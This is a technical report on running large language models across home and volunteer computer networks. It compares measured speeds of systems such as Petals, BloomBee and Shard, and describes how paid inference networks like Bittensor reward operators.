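Nodes can process tokens for several users in one pass, which is called batching. A pass for two requests takes about as long as a pass for one, because memory speed limits decoding and each node reads its parameters only once per pass. If ten people shared the three-node Llama 2 chain at an RTT of 100 ms, total throughput could approach 16 tokens per second, though each person would still get at most 1.57.

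Memory limits the size of the batch. Prime Intellect calculates that an H100 would need to process about 295 requests at once before computation became the bottleneck, but with Llama 2 13B and texts of 4,096 tokens, the KV caches would fill an 80 GB card after 15 requests.

Large batches also make bandwidth important again. In Chen and colleagues' test across three US states, a batch of 32 requests sent 416 KB per hop, or 13 KB per request. The slowest connection ran at 76.5 Mbit/s, so sending a batch would take about 45 ms and sending one request less than 2 ms. The measured transfer time was 58 ms, compared with about 41 ms for calculation.

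BloomBee hides some of this time through micro-batching, which splits a batch into smaller groups. Ideally, each stage then takes as long as the slower of calculation and transfer, instead of their sum. With the figures above, that means 58 ms instead of 99 ms, or up to 1.7 times the throughput. For a batch of 32 split into two groups, the measured gains were 5% at 250 Mbit/s, 18% at 125 Mbit/s and 40% at 20 Mbit/s.

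Prime Intellect argues that splitting a batch into micro-batches does not speed up decoding. A GPU has to read all its parameters again for each micro-batch, so four micro-batches take about four times as long as one full batch, and the repeated reading uses up the time saved on waiting.

This argument leaves out the time it takes to send a large batch over a slow connection. Halving a batch halves that time, although the GPU takes nearly as long to process it and the delay from distance stays the same. That would explain why BloomBee gains most on slow connections and switches micro-batching off on fast ones. Neither batching nor micro-batching speeds up a single user's answer.

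### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding can speed up a single answer. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the client sends them through the chain together so that the large model can check them in one pass. The client keeps the predictions before the first mistake and replaces the mistaken token with the large model's choice. If the large model always picks its most likely token, the output is the same as without speculative decoding.

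Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, calculate how much network delay speculative decoding saves. If a chain has N nodes, each hop takes time t, and each pass yields k accepted tokens, the method saves (N − 1) × t × (k − 1) / k per token, excluding the trips to and from the client. With four nodes, 50 ms per hop and four accepted tokens, it removes 112.5 ms of a 150 ms delay. They measured speedups of up to 2.59 times, but on datacenter GPUs with 100-gigabit connections, so the result doesn't test the method over the internet.

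The guesses also add data and calculation to every pass. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth at which speculation breaks even, counting one hop per node:

S* = B × (g − a) × D / [(a − 1) × t + (a − m) × C − q / n]

- B is the number of requests in the batch.
- g is the number of guesses per request, and a is the average number of tokens accepted per pass.
- D is the data per token, and t is the fixed delay of a hop.
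- C is one node's calculation time for an ordinary pass, and m is how many times longer a pass with guesses takes.
- q is the time the draft model needs for each set of guesses, and n is the number of nodes.

The numerator is the extra data, and the denominator is the time saved. Speculation helps if the real bandwidth is above S*. If the denominator is zero or negative, because the guesses are poor or the draft model is slow, speculation doesn't help at any bandwidth.

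This example uses the 13 KB per token and 41 ms of calculation from the three-state test, and assumes a 50 ms delay, three nodes, 16 guesses, three accepted tokens, m = 1.5 and 30 ms of drafting. For a batch of 32, the extra data is 32 × 13 × 13 KB, or about 5.4 MB, and the time saved is 100 + 61.5 − 10 = 151.5 ms. The break-even bandwidth is therefore about 286 Mbit/s, which many home connections can't reach. For one user, with the other values unchanged, it is about 9 Mbit/s.

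BloomBee lowers the threshold by having the first node discard unlikely guesses. In tests, this removed 60% of the guesses and kept 96% of the acceptance rate, which would reduce the bandwidth needed in the example to about 83 Mbit/s on the later hops. Even with pruning, speculation raised throughput by only 1% at 500 Mbit/s for batches of 32, and reduced it from 95 to 75 tokens per second at 250 Mbit/s.

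The speedup also depends on the type of text. Cunningham used a method that collects guesses from earlier passes instead of running a draft model. The method needed about 1.15 to 1.20 accepted tokens per pass to break even. Generation was 27% faster for computer code, which is repetitive and yielded 1.43 tokens per pass, but no faster for creative writing, which yielded 1.12.

A client can go further by sending new guesses before the earlier ones come back. In *Shard*, the documentation of a 2026 inference program, the developer leyten describes running GLM-5.2 on machines across six US states, with six GPUs holding the model's layers and a seventh machine running the draft model. Working one token at a time, the system generated 1.87 tokens per second. Ordinary speculation raised this only to 1.99, probably because the draft model took about 50 ms per guess. Sending results straight back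 from the last node, instead of through the whole chain, shortened the loop from twelve hops to seven and raised the speed to 2.94.

The large gain came from keeping several groups of guesses in the chain at once, each based on the assumption that the previous group was right. A wrong guess wastes the work on the groups behind it, but the machines no longer wait for each round trip. This raised the speed to 16.6 tokens per second, and a faster draft model brought it to about 30. *Speculative Pipeline Decoding* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design in which a pipeline with n stages works on n tokens of the same text at once.

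The ceiling in the table therefore applies only when the client waits for each token before sending the next. In another of leyten's tests, a 120-billion-parameter model ran on three RTX 4090 gaming cards in different states, with network round-trip time limiting its speed. Moving the coordinating machine closer to the others cut a full loop from 174 ms to 102 ms. At one token per loop, that would allow fewer than 10 tokens per second, but the system produced about 40.

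Filling the chain with one user's guesses leaves less capacity for other users. For this reason, Delphi Digital's *decentralized inference everything you need to know* (2026), an investment research article, says the next thing to look for from Shard is outside tests with many simultaneous requests.

### Mixture-of-experts models and long reasoning

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the nodes must still hold all of them in memory, so the chain of nodes is no shorter. GLM-5.2 uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, so 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters are active, according to *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*, another post on NVIDIA's forum. At 4 bits per parameter, the GPUs read about 20 GB per token instead of 372 GB. On cards that read 1 TB per second, that takes 20 ms instead of 372 ms. But with six nodes and 50 ms per hop, the network delay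 is still 350 ms per token, so the speed rises only from 1.4 to 2.7 tokens per second.

Cunningham estimates that network delay is shorter relative to calculation time for larger models, assuming a single remote server holds all the middle layers. The round-trip time was 4.9 times the remote calculation time for a 7-billion-parameter model, but would be only 0.4 to 0.8 times the remote calculation time for a model with 405 billion parameters, all of them active. In a network of gaming cards, however, a larger model needs more nodes, so the delay grows as well.

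Spreading each layer's experts over different machines would be no better, because tokens would have to travel to their experts and back in layer after layer, much as in tensor parallelism. *SiFAR* adds that some experts receive more work than others, which leaves part of the hardware underused.

Low speeds matter more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. At 5 tokens per second, a 500-token reply takes 100 seconds, but the user can read it as it appears. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer doesn't begin for 33 minutes. The wait is almost two hours at the twelve-node ceiling of 1.5 tokens per second, and under six minutes at Shard's 30 tokens per second. Low speeds matter less for large jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as generating training data.

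### Keeping the whole model on one machine

A whole-model network avoids the repeated delay, because one node generates the whole answer. With 50 ms each way, the network adds about 0.1 seconds in total, apart from the time needed to send the text. A three-node chain working one token at a time adds 100 seconds to a 500-token answer.

The Mesh LLM project page *decentralized inference* lists a 17 GB model at 68 tokens per second on one machine, 21 when split over two machines on Wi-Fi, and 12 to 13 over three. Split between Sydney and Queensland, with a round-trip time of about 20 ms, the model ran at 10 to 25 tokens per second.

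Splitting a model that fits on one machine also reduces total throughput. A longer chain has memory for more requests, but Prime Intellect calculates that the extra memory helps only if a pass through the whole model takes longer than the delay of one hop. Suppose four machines can each hold the model and complete a pass in 20 ms, and each hop takes 100 ms. Working separately, the four machines complete 200 batches per second. As a chain, they need 420 ms per pass, so even with batches four times as large, they process the equivalent of fewer than ten of the original batches per second.

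The drawback is that the model has to fit in memory. A 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 takes up about 365 GB, and owners on NVIDIA's forum described spreading it over four machines with 128 GB each. Few home computers could hold the whole model, so a network of ordinary owners would have to split it or offer a smaller one.

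## What controlled experiments have measured

Network delay limits how fast a model split across computers can answer, but measured speeds are often well below that limit because old graphics cards, unoptimized software and other users' requests add further delay. Researchers usually measure these effects on datacenter GPUs and use software to slow the connections between them. These tests are easy to repeat but leave out much of what happens on home connections.

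### Petals on 14 machines

In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on 14 personal and university machines in Europe and North America. The machines' GPUs ranged from RTX 3060 and 2080 Ti gaming cards to A5000 workstation cards, and their connections ran at 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s. A single user received 0.83 tokens per second when the text was 128 tokens long and 0.79 when it was 2,048, so a 500-token answer would take about ten minutes.

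Someone with a single card could instead have used offloading. Borzunov and colleagues calculated in 2023 that even an infinitely fast GPU would generate only 0.18 tokens per second this way. The 14 machines were 4.6 times as fast as that. Real offloading software was much slower, at about 0.05 tokens per second on an A100 datacenter card. The abstract puts the advantage of Petals over offloading at up to ten times, which is closer to the result from three A100s on a fast emulated network (1.71 tokens per second) than to the result from the 14 real machines.

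The researchers also ran BLOOM without Petals on three A100s inside one server, where Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs directly. It generated 2.46 tokens per second, three times the speed of the 14 machines. This speed reflects the limits of the software they used, although they call it an upper bound for these GPUs. An A100 with 80 GB of memory reads about 2 TB per second, so reading BLOOM's 176 GB of 8-bit weights once per token would take about 0.09 seconds, allowing roughly 11 tokens per second. A well-tuned server would therefore probably have been more than three times as fast as the volunteer-style network.

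Petals also loses its advantage over offloading when the job is to process a lot of existing text, as in fine-tuning, because an offloading GPU then does far more work each time it loads a layer. With 64 texts of 128 tokens each, the 14 machines handled 179 tokens per second. The calculated limit for offloading on a single A100, given enough ordinary memory, was 170.

### Several users at once

Pooling compares better with offloading when all the owners want answers at the same time. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on ten servers with one RTX 3090 each and let ten clients generate text at once. On a fast local network, each client received 1.17 tokens per second, compared with 1.65 for a client that had the servers to itself. At 100 Mbit/s and a round-trip time of 100 ms, each received 0.34. If the ten owners had worked separately with offloading, each would have had about 0.04. Pooling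 was therefore 27 times as fast as offloading on the local network and eight times as fast on the slower one.

Real users start at different times and pause between requests. To reflect this, *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) tested Petals with requests that arrived at random. The nine servers ran on three A100 GPUs, one of which was divided into seven small virtual GPUs. The emulated network had a round-trip time of 100 ms and a bandwidth of 100 Mbit/s between clusters. The researchers sent BLOOM 100 short prompts, one every two seconds on average, and asked for up to 128 tokens each. For users far from all the servers, Petals took 5.14 seconds per token, including the wait for the first one, or 11 minutes for a full answer.

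The network caused little of this, since one token's data took only about 0.12 seconds to travel between clusters. The main problem was memory. Petals filled most of each GPU with model layers and reserved a fixed amount of space for KV caches, however many people were using the system. There was often no free memory for new requests, so clients had to wait and try again, with pauses that could grow to a minute.

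Sun and colleagues wrote a planner that leaves room for the expected number of simultaneous requests. It put 41 layers on each A100 and three on each small GPU, compared with 53 and four under Petals. Holding fewer layers per server can make chains longer, which by itself adds delay. Even so, the time per token fell to 1.34 seconds, and a full answer took just under three minutes. Most of the gain came from a shorter wait for the first token.

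The researchers repeated the test with up to 26 virtual servers on eight A100s, arranged like the networks of real internet providers. Across both sets of experiments, Petals took 3.8 to 7.1 seconds per token, while the new planner took 0.95 to 2.0 seconds. A speed measured with one user, such as the 0.83 tokens per second on the 14 machines, is therefore a poor predictor of speed on a busy network.

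### Parallax on gaming cards in data centers

The abstract of the Parallax paper describes tests on "real volunteer nodes", but in describing the set-up, Tong and colleagues report using machines in several data centers, five with an RTX 5090 and two with an RTX 4090. The machines communicated over public networks with an average delay of 10 ms. These are gaming cards, but the test did not include home upload speeds, home routers or owners who switch their machines off.

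The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter it takes about 64 GB, so it needs at least three of these cards. At 4 bits it would take about 16 GB and fit on any one of them, so an owner would not need to split it.

The researchers replayed requests from two collections of real chatbot conversations and compared Parallax with HexGen, an earlier system that fixes the division of the work in advance. Parallax's throughput was on average 1.58 times HexGen's across all the tests, and 3.6 times in the best case, with 0.40 requests completed per second against 0.11. In one test with the model at 8 bits, which reduces the need for communication, Parallax completed 0.43 requests per second and HexGen 0.33. The experiments do not include Petals, although the paper criticizes it for its lack of overall planning.

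The paper's response times are in milliseconds, which is implausible. In one test at 16 bits, the average request took 37.6 ms with Parallax and 69.7 ms with HexGen. But a pass through three machines includes at least two hops of about 10 ms each, and reading 64 GB of weights at an RTX 5090's roughly 1.8 TB per second adds about 36 ms. A single token would therefore take more than 50 ms, and a chatbot's reply has many tokens.

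The throughput also indicates that the times are probably in seconds, not milliseconds. The average number of requests in progress equals the number completed per second multiplied by the time each one takes. At 0.40 requests per second and 37.6 ms each, the system would be working on 0.015 requests on average, so it would be idle more than 98% of the time. At 37.6 seconds each, it would be working on about 15, which is reasonable for seven busy cards.

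The comparison with HexGen still holds if both systems' times are given in the same wrong unit. But the unit determines whether a user waits a fraction of a second for a reply or 38 seconds on average, and 111 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases. The paper also measures throughput in requests rather than tokens, so the figure can't be converted into a speed per user.

### BloomBee on slow connections

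Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee after finding that communication took 57% of the time when Petals ran across three US states. That test used three RTX 5090s and Meta's LLaMA-30B. Each hop sent 416 KB to the next machine, which took 58 ms, compared with 10 ms in a datacenter. Moving the data between the GPU, ordinary memory and the network card took only 3 ms, so speeding up that part would have saved little time.

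The main comparison of BloomBee with other systems used machines in one cluster, with the bandwidth between them reduced in steps from 45 Gbit/s to 500 Mbit/s, then 250, 125 and 20 Mbit/s. At 20 Mbit/s, BloomBee generated 67 tokens per second with LLaMA-30B, 1.76 times as fast as Petals and 1.46 times as fast as Helix, another system for mixed GPUs. Compression alone raised throughput by 18%, micro-batching alone by 40%, and the two together by 76%.

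The 67 tokens per second were spread over 32 requests, so each user would have received about two tokens per second. In a conversation, that would be slower than most people read, but BloomBee was built for jobs where nobody is waiting for the output.

The slow connection is only part of the explanation. Even at 45 Gbit/s, a batch of 128-token answers took 40 seconds without speculative decoding, or 3.2 tokens per second for each user. An RTX 5090 could read the model's roughly 65 GB of weights in about 36 ms, which would allow about 27 passes per second. Most of the gap between 27 and 3.2 must come from the software. BloomBee and Petals use the same code for the model's calculations, so comparing them can show which communicates better, but not how close either comes to a well-tuned server.

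The emulated network also seems to have had less delay than the real internet. At 500 Mbit/s, sending 416 KB takes 6.7 ms, and the measured transfer took 7 ms, which leaves almost no time for the delay that distance adds. At 20 Mbit/s, each pass took about 480 ms. If those machines had also been 50 ms apart, four hops could have added 200 ms to each pass. Throughput would then have fallen to around 47 tokens per second, or 1.5 per user.

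A further test used real distances, with one GPU each in California, New Jersey and Canada, connected at 280 to 643 Mbit/s. BloomBee generated 108 tokens per second in total, Petals 89 and Helix 66. BloomBee's 21% lead over Petals was much smaller than on the slowest emulated network, as expected with faster connections. The paper's text lists the GPUs as an A100 and two RTX 4090s, but a summary table lists an A100 and two RTX 5090s. All three systems ran on the same machines, so this discrepancy matters less for the ranking than for comparing the speeds with other experiments.

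BloomBee can also use a shorter chain of GPUs by moving the KV cache into ordinary memory. At 20 Mbit/s, LLaMA-30B ran 22% faster on two GPUs than on three because the data made one fewer hop. At a rental price of $0.56 per GPU per hour, the two-GPU chain produced 1.82 times as many tokens per dollar. On the fastest network, it produced only 2% more tokens per dollar.

### Mixture-of-experts models

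Nearly all of these experiments tested dense models, which use every parameter for every token, but the largest open-weight models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models. Chen and colleagues also tested a small mixture-of-experts model from 2023, Mixtral-8×7B, which uses two of the eight experts in each layer for each token. They divided its layers among four GPUs and ran 32 requests together.

Total throughput fell from 93 tokens per second at 45 Gbit/s to 78 at 500 Mbit/s, 53 at 125 Mbit/s and 33 at 20 Mbit/s. At the slowest setting, each user would have received about one token per second. Each GPU took 38 to 40 ms per pass in every test, but the first transfer between machines grew from 4 ms to 210 ms. That is about twice as long as it should take to send 256 KB at 20 Mbit/s, based on bandwidth alone.

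Falcon-40B, a dense model, fell from 63 to 29 tokens per second over the same range. This drop was smaller, but Falcon-40B ran on three GPUs with fewer hops, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

Splitting each batch into micro-batches made Mixtral 19% slower on the fastest network and 11% faster on the slowest. These results support both Prime Intellect's argument that splitting a batch wastes time rereading the model's weights and the reply that splitting can still help when large transfers are slow.

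A different design puts the experts on different machines, so tokens have to travel between machines within each layer. *Multi-Turn Distributed Inference with Mixture of Experts for 6G Edge--Cloud Networks* (2026) describes a test of this design with Mixtral on a single server with eight A100s. The emulated connections carry 10 to 80 Gbit/s with delays of 2 to 20 ms. These might suit a telephone company's own sites, but even the slowest has 500 times the bandwidth of a 20 Mbit/s home upload.

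Mixtral is also much smaller than current models. It has eight experts per layer and fits on four GPUs, while Kimi K3 has 896 experts and would need around ninety single-GPU machines. The six-state run of GLM-5.2 on Shard used a model closer in size to current ones, but it served only one user.

### Tests over a real connection

Cunningham split each model between a local RTX 3090 behind an ordinary router and a rented GPU. With speculation and a round-trip time of about 80 ms, Mistral 7B ran at 8.7 to 9.3 tokens per second, and Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters, ran at 7.8 to 8.7. The larger model was only slightly slower because both models needed one round trip per pass.

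The way the program packaged and sent its data had a large effect on speed. Early versions converted the activations to text and sent each batch as a separate web request, which produced 1.4 to 5.3 tokens per second. Later versions kept a connection open and sent the activations as raw numbers, reaching 7.8 to 10.9 tokens per second before speculative decoding was added. The hardware also changed between versions, so the software doesn't account for all of the improvement.

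This is much faster than Petals on 14 machines, but the task is easier. The models are less than a tenth of BLOOM's size, and they run on only two machines, the remote one in a datacenter that stays on overnight.

Song and colleagues tested speculative decoding over fast datacenter connections rather than the internet, using models of about 8 billion parameters that would have fit on any one of their cards. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B ran 2.56 times as fast with their method as with ordinary decoding, and 2.31 times as fast with Eagle3, an existing method for centralized systems. Their method was therefore about 11% faster than Eagle3.

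Some of the speedup came from checking the guesses less strictly. If a token seems unimportant, the method lets the large model accept a guess it would otherwise reject. Relaxing the check slightly left the share of correctly solved problems almost unchanged, at 84.8% compared with 85.4%. Relaxing it further raised the speedup only to 2.62 times and lowered the share to 80.5%.

### When nodes fail

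Borzunov and colleagues used a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM to compare Petals' recovery method with restarting and with running without a cache. They split the model's 30 layers among four older gaming GPUs in one computer and reset a stage at random to simulate a failure.

Without failures, restarting was the fastest of the three methods for 1,024 tokens, at 15.5 tokens per second. Petals ran at 10.7, and its developers attribute the gap to less mature code. At one failure per 10,000 transfers, restarting slowed to 11.8 while Petals stayed at 10.7. At one per 1,000, restarting fell to 0.48 and Petals to 7.76. At one per 100, restarting did not finish within an hour, while Petals ran at 2.17 and the method without a cache at 0.89.

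One failure per 1,000 transfers means about four failures in a 1,024-token text. The run took 36 seconds longer than one without failures, so each failure added roughly nine seconds. In practice, owners would leave much less often. If 14 owners each stayed online for two hours on average, one would leave about every nine minutes, and a nine-second pause would be a minor nuisance.

On the other hand, the test conditions made recovery quick. A replacement was always available, and the stored inputs moved within one computer with no bandwidth limit. Over home connections, sending a new node the inputs for 1,000 tokens of a GPT-3-sized model could add 2 to 10 seconds. A network with no spare copy of the missing layers would also have to wait while a node loaded them. The researchers also shut down random servers in the larger system, but only to check that the output was still correct.

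Parallax (Tong et al.) provides even less evidence on this point. It reports how quickly the scheduler can compute a new plan when GPUs join or leave, but not what happens to users' requests during the change. Loading several gigabytes of new layers would take far longer than computing the plan.

*Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery from machine failures on rented machines in four data centers across the United States. Each machine had an A10, a datacenter GPU with 24 GB of memory, and each group of four ran a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. With ordinary serving software, losing one machine stops the whole group until a replacement starts and loads its weights. KevlarFlow lets the other three use a machine in another group that holds the same layers as the lost one. It also copies each request's KV cache to a second machine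 in advance, so an answer can continue from where it stopped.

KevlarFlow recovered in 30 seconds, compared with ten minutes for existing systems, a figure Qian and colleagues take from earlier research. During failures, the average request finished 3.1 times as fast as with the standard software. The average wait for the first token was 379 times shorter, but mainly because the standard system's queue grows quickly once it loses half or a quarter of its capacity.

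A volunteer network could borrow nodes in the same way, but copying the cache would be harder. The machines in KevlarFlow's test had 1 Gbit/s connections, and all four members of a group were normally in the same data center. In older models, the cache is also far larger than the inputs Petals stores, though the difference would be smaller in newer models with compact caches.

### Passing whole requests between nodes

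Whole-model networks avoid most of these problems, but they still need a way to choose which node answers each request. Nair and Saini (2026), in *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network*, studied forwarding requests to nodes that can reuse their KV cache. If two prompts begin with the same text, a node that has processed the first can reuse that part of its cache for the second. Each node in their system keeps a rough record of what the others have cached and forwards a request to the one whose cache matches the most text from the start of the prompt.

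In one experiment, four nodes ran as separate programs on one H100 GPU, with artificial delay added between them. The requests were multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by five worked examples from the same subject, so requests in the same subject shared a long beginning. With a delay of 2 ms, forwarding requests between nodes reduced the average response time from 0.323 to 0.310 seconds. When 80% of the questions came from 20% of the subjects, forwarding reduced the average from 0.266 to 0.206 seconds. But with a delay of 200 ms, forwarding raised the average from 0.323 to 0.785 seconds, because sending a request to another node took longer than the processing time it saved.

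Each answer was a single token, which makes any delay look large. For a 500-token answer, neither an extra half-second nor the time saved by reusing the cache would matter much. The nodes also handled one request at a time, so the test doesn't cover the more common reason for forwarding, a busy first node.

### Per-user speed and total throughput

The following table compares the main results. For BloomBee, the speed per user is the total divided by the 32 requests in the batch. For Petals with ten users, the total is the speed per user multiplied by ten. The last two rows are calculated rather than measured.

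| System and model | Machines and network | Requests at once | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, BLOOM 176B | 14 machines on two continents | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Petals, BLOOM 176B | 10 RTX 3090s, emulated, 100 ms RTT | 10 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| Petals, BLOOM 176B | 9 virtual servers, emulated, 100 ms RTT between clusters | Random arrivals | 0.19, including waiting | Not reported |
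| No network, BLOOM 176B | 8 A100s | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| No network, BLOOM 176B | 8 A100s | 32 | 3.1 | 101 |
| Petals, Llama 2 70B | 3 T4s, emulated, 100 ms RTT | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Parallax, Qwen3-32B | 7 gaming cards in data centers, 10 ms delay | Not reported | Not reported | 0.40 requests/s |
| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | 3 RTX 5090s, emulated, 20 Mbit/s | 32 | 2.1 | 67 |
| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | 3 sites in the US and Canada | 32 | 3.4 | 108 |
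| BloomBee, Mixtral-8×7B | 4 GPUs, emulated, 20 Mbit/s | 32 | 1.1 | 36 |
| Split with a rented GPU, Mistral NeMo 12B | 2 machines, about 80 ms RTT | 1 | 7.8–8.7 | 7.8–8.7 |
| Shard, GLM-5.2 744B | 7 machines in six US states | 1 | About 30 | About 30 |
| One Apple M4 Max, 70B model at 4 bits | No network | 1 | 10–11 (calculated) | 10–11 |
| One H100, 70B model at 4 bits | Datacenter | 1 | About 90 (calculated) | About 90 |

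*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates generation speed from how fast a chip can read its memory. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 38 GB, and the GPU has to read all of it for each token. The calculation assumes that an Apple M4 Max, a laptop and desktop chip with a large shared memory, reads 400 GB per second and that an H100 reads 3,350 GB per second. Dividing by 38 GB gives about 10.5 tokens per second for the M4 Max and 88 for the H100.

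These rows can be compared fairly closely with the Petals test of Llama 2, which also has 70 billion parameters and ran at 4 bits. Three machines 100 ms apart produced 1.57 tokens per second, about a seventh of the calculated speed of one Apple machine and less than a fiftieth of that of an H100. The comparison is partly unfair to Petals, because the T4 is an old datacenter card that reads only about 320 GB per second, and because real software on the Apple machine or the H100 would fall short of the calculated speed. The same calculation gives three T4s about 8 tokens per second, but they produced 2.29 even with almost no delay.

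Anyone who owns a machine with enough memory still has little reason to split a model of this size across a network. In the calculation, 10 tokens per second counts as adequate for one person's chat. A network is more useful to people whose machines have too little memory, or for models too large for any home machine.

A datacenter's advantage over a volunteer network grows when it serves many users at once. On eight A100s, Borzunov and colleagues raised BLOOM's total throughput from 4.2 to 101 tokens per second by processing 32 requests at once, while each user still got three quarters of the original speed. The ten-card Petals network with 100 ms of delay served ten users at a total of 3.4 tokens per second. A modern commercial service would process larger batches on faster GPUs, so the H100 row understates its total capacity.

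Shard's 30 tokens per second is the highest measured speed per user in the table, and it was reached with by far the largest model. Shard keeps several groups of guesses in the chain at once, so it doesn't have to wait for each round trip as the older systems do. The earlier speeds were therefore limited by the software of the time as well as by the internet. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run one of the newer programs on the same cards with the same model, first in one rack and then in separate homes, with many users and with owners free to leave.

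## What running networks show about supply, use and pay

Running networks have the home connections, simultaneous users and unreliable GPU owners that most experiments leave out, but outsiders can measure less of what happens in them. Some networks publish a live list of nodes, and some record payments on a blockchain. For the rest, outsiders have only the figures the operator chooses to release.

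### Volunteer networks

The public Petals swarm still splits models across volunteers' machines, and neither users nor node owners pay or open an account with the project. The software supports models as large as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which at 4 bits would need at least nine 24 GB cards. However, the swarm can run a model only when volunteers are hosting every layer. The project's monitoring page lists the nodes online and the layers each one holds, so anyone can check whether a model is fully hosted. The swarm's size in late 2026 is uncertain, and any count would soon be out of date as volunteers come and go.

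AI Horde is a whole-model network that began with image generation and now also serves text models, mostly ones small enough for a gaming card. A central server keeps the queue, and each volunteer's machine requests jobs that suit the models it has loaded. Volunteers earn points called kudos, which move their own requests up the queue. People can use AI Horde anonymously, but they wait behind users with kudos. The project forbids trading kudos for money. The Petals developers proposed a similar points scheme in 2022 but left it for later.

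Other groups share a model only among themselves. *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* (Belshaw and Watson, 2026) describes plans for an online session with SwarmLLM, which divides one model among the devices in a shared "room". Participants join with a short code and no account, and more capable machines take more of the model. Belshaw and Watson had first planned to use co/core, a cooperative whose members run AI jobs for one another and keep a public record of completed work, but they switched because they wanted a group to run one model together and see the output at the same time. A private room like this wouldn't appear in any count of public networks.

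### Paid networks

Darkbloom's router sends each request to the most capable Mac available. Customers pay per token. Each supplier's Mac must belong to a Darkbloom account, and Darkbloom pays suppliers through Stripe Connect, which transfers the money to a bank account or debit card. Stripe checks the identity of people who receive money, so a Darkbloom supplier is much less anonymous than a Petals volunteer.

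Chutes also sends each request to an operator who holds the whole model, but most of its operators run datacenter GPUs. Operators register a crypto wallet on Bittensor, while customers open an account with Chutes and pay per token or by subscription.

Akash and io.net are GPU rental marketplaces. On Akash, a renter posts the hardware they need and providers bid for the job, with the lease recorded on a blockchain. Many of the providers are small hosting companies. The company behind io.net gathers GPUs from datacenters, crypto miners and individuals, and rents them out through its own site.

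Salad, a Utah company, gets most of its capacity from gaming PCs. It reports more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (September 2026). The article also covers two smaller startups, both aiming at small models. Evolving Edge, in Austin, was running an open beta that distributes jobs with Ray, a program also used inside datacenters. Far Labs, in Abu Dhabi, was about to launch a service that splits each model across several machines. It promises a latency of 100 milliseconds or less. If that figure covers one full pass through all the machines, it allows about 10 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

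| Network | Is the model split between owners? | Main supply | Coordinator | Identity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | Yes | Volunteers' GPUs | None | No account | Free |
| AI Horde | No | Volunteers' GPUs | Project's server | Users can be anonymous | Free, with priority for kudos |
| Darkbloom | No | Private Macs | Eigen Labs | Accounts; suppliers use Stripe | 7 to 75 cents per million output tokens |
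| Chutes | No | Mostly datacenter GPUs | Chutes, with payment through Bittensor | Customer account; supplier's wallet | Per token or subscription |
| Akash | Renter decides | Mostly hosting companies | Auction on a blockchain | Crypto wallet | Set by bids |
| io.net | Renter decides | Datacenters, miners, individuals | Company | Account | Hourly |
| Salad | Renter decides | Gaming PCs | Company | Account | Hourly |

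None of the paid services in the table normally splits a model between strangers' machines. Not splitting it avoids the network delay and makes it simpler to work out whom to pay.

### What the numbers count

Salad's figure of 60,000 is the total number of machines. It doesn't show how many are running language models, since customers can also use the GPUs for other work, such as producing images. It also doesn't show how long each machine is active, which may be ten minutes or all day.

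Token counts can also mislead, because a very large total may represent modest amounts of computing and revenue. The Block's *0G Private Computer Passes 400 Billion Tokens as Compute Finance Goes Live* (2026), a sponsored article, puts the total for a service from the blockchain project 0G at 400 billion tokens. A hundred datacenter GPUs, each processing 1,000 tokens per second, would reach that total in 46 days. At 25 cents per million tokens, customers would have paid $100,000. The total comes from 0G itself, and it doesn't show how many customers there were or how many of the tokens were repeated text in long prompts.

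Blockchain records are stronger evidence for some questions because anyone can check how many tokens a network has issued, which wallets received them, and how much each wallet has staked. On Akash, anyone can also count leases and add up what renters paid. But wallet counts don't show how many people take part, since a person can own several wallets or share one with others. An operator can also rent its own machines or send itself requests, and the payments would look the same as an outside customer's. Stripe and Eigen Labs hold Darkbloom's payment records, which an auditor could check but the public can't.

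Neither kind of record shows who the final users are or what they use the models for. If a reseller buys a million answers through one account, the reseller appears as a single customer. The records also don't show where a GPU is unless the operator collects and publishes that information. This limits any estimate of how much inference has moved from datacenters to people's homes.

### How token payment works

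Bittensor consists of many subnets, including Chutes, each of which pays operators for a particular service. Validators check the operators' work. They stake tokens, meaning they lock them up, and those with more stake have more influence over who gets paid. People who don't want to check work themselves can lend their stake to a validator and share its income.

The validators then give each operator a score, based on how much work it did and how well. Bittensor combines the scores with a rule called Yuma consensus. For each operator, the rule finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and it lowers any score above that level. Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give an operator scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.90. Only 25% of the stake supports a score of 0.90, but 65% supports at least 0.30, so the rule cuts the 0.90 to 0.30. The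 operator's weighted result is

0.40 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.265

Without the cut, it would have been 0.415. The rule stops a validator with a small stake from over-rewarding a friend, but it can't stop a group that holds most of the stake from doing so.

Next, the blockchain issues new tokens. Under the standard split, 41% of a subnet's new tokens go to operators in proportion to their results, 41% to validators and those who lent them stake, and 18% to the subnet's owner. Operators can keep their tokens in the hope that the price rises, or sell them to pay for electricity and hardware.

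Customer fees are a separate stream of money. A customer pays the company that runs the service, and the company can spend the fee on its own costs, pass it to operators, or use it to buy tokens, which supports their price. If the company passes nothing on directly, the operators' combined daily income is

0.41 × new tokens per day × token price

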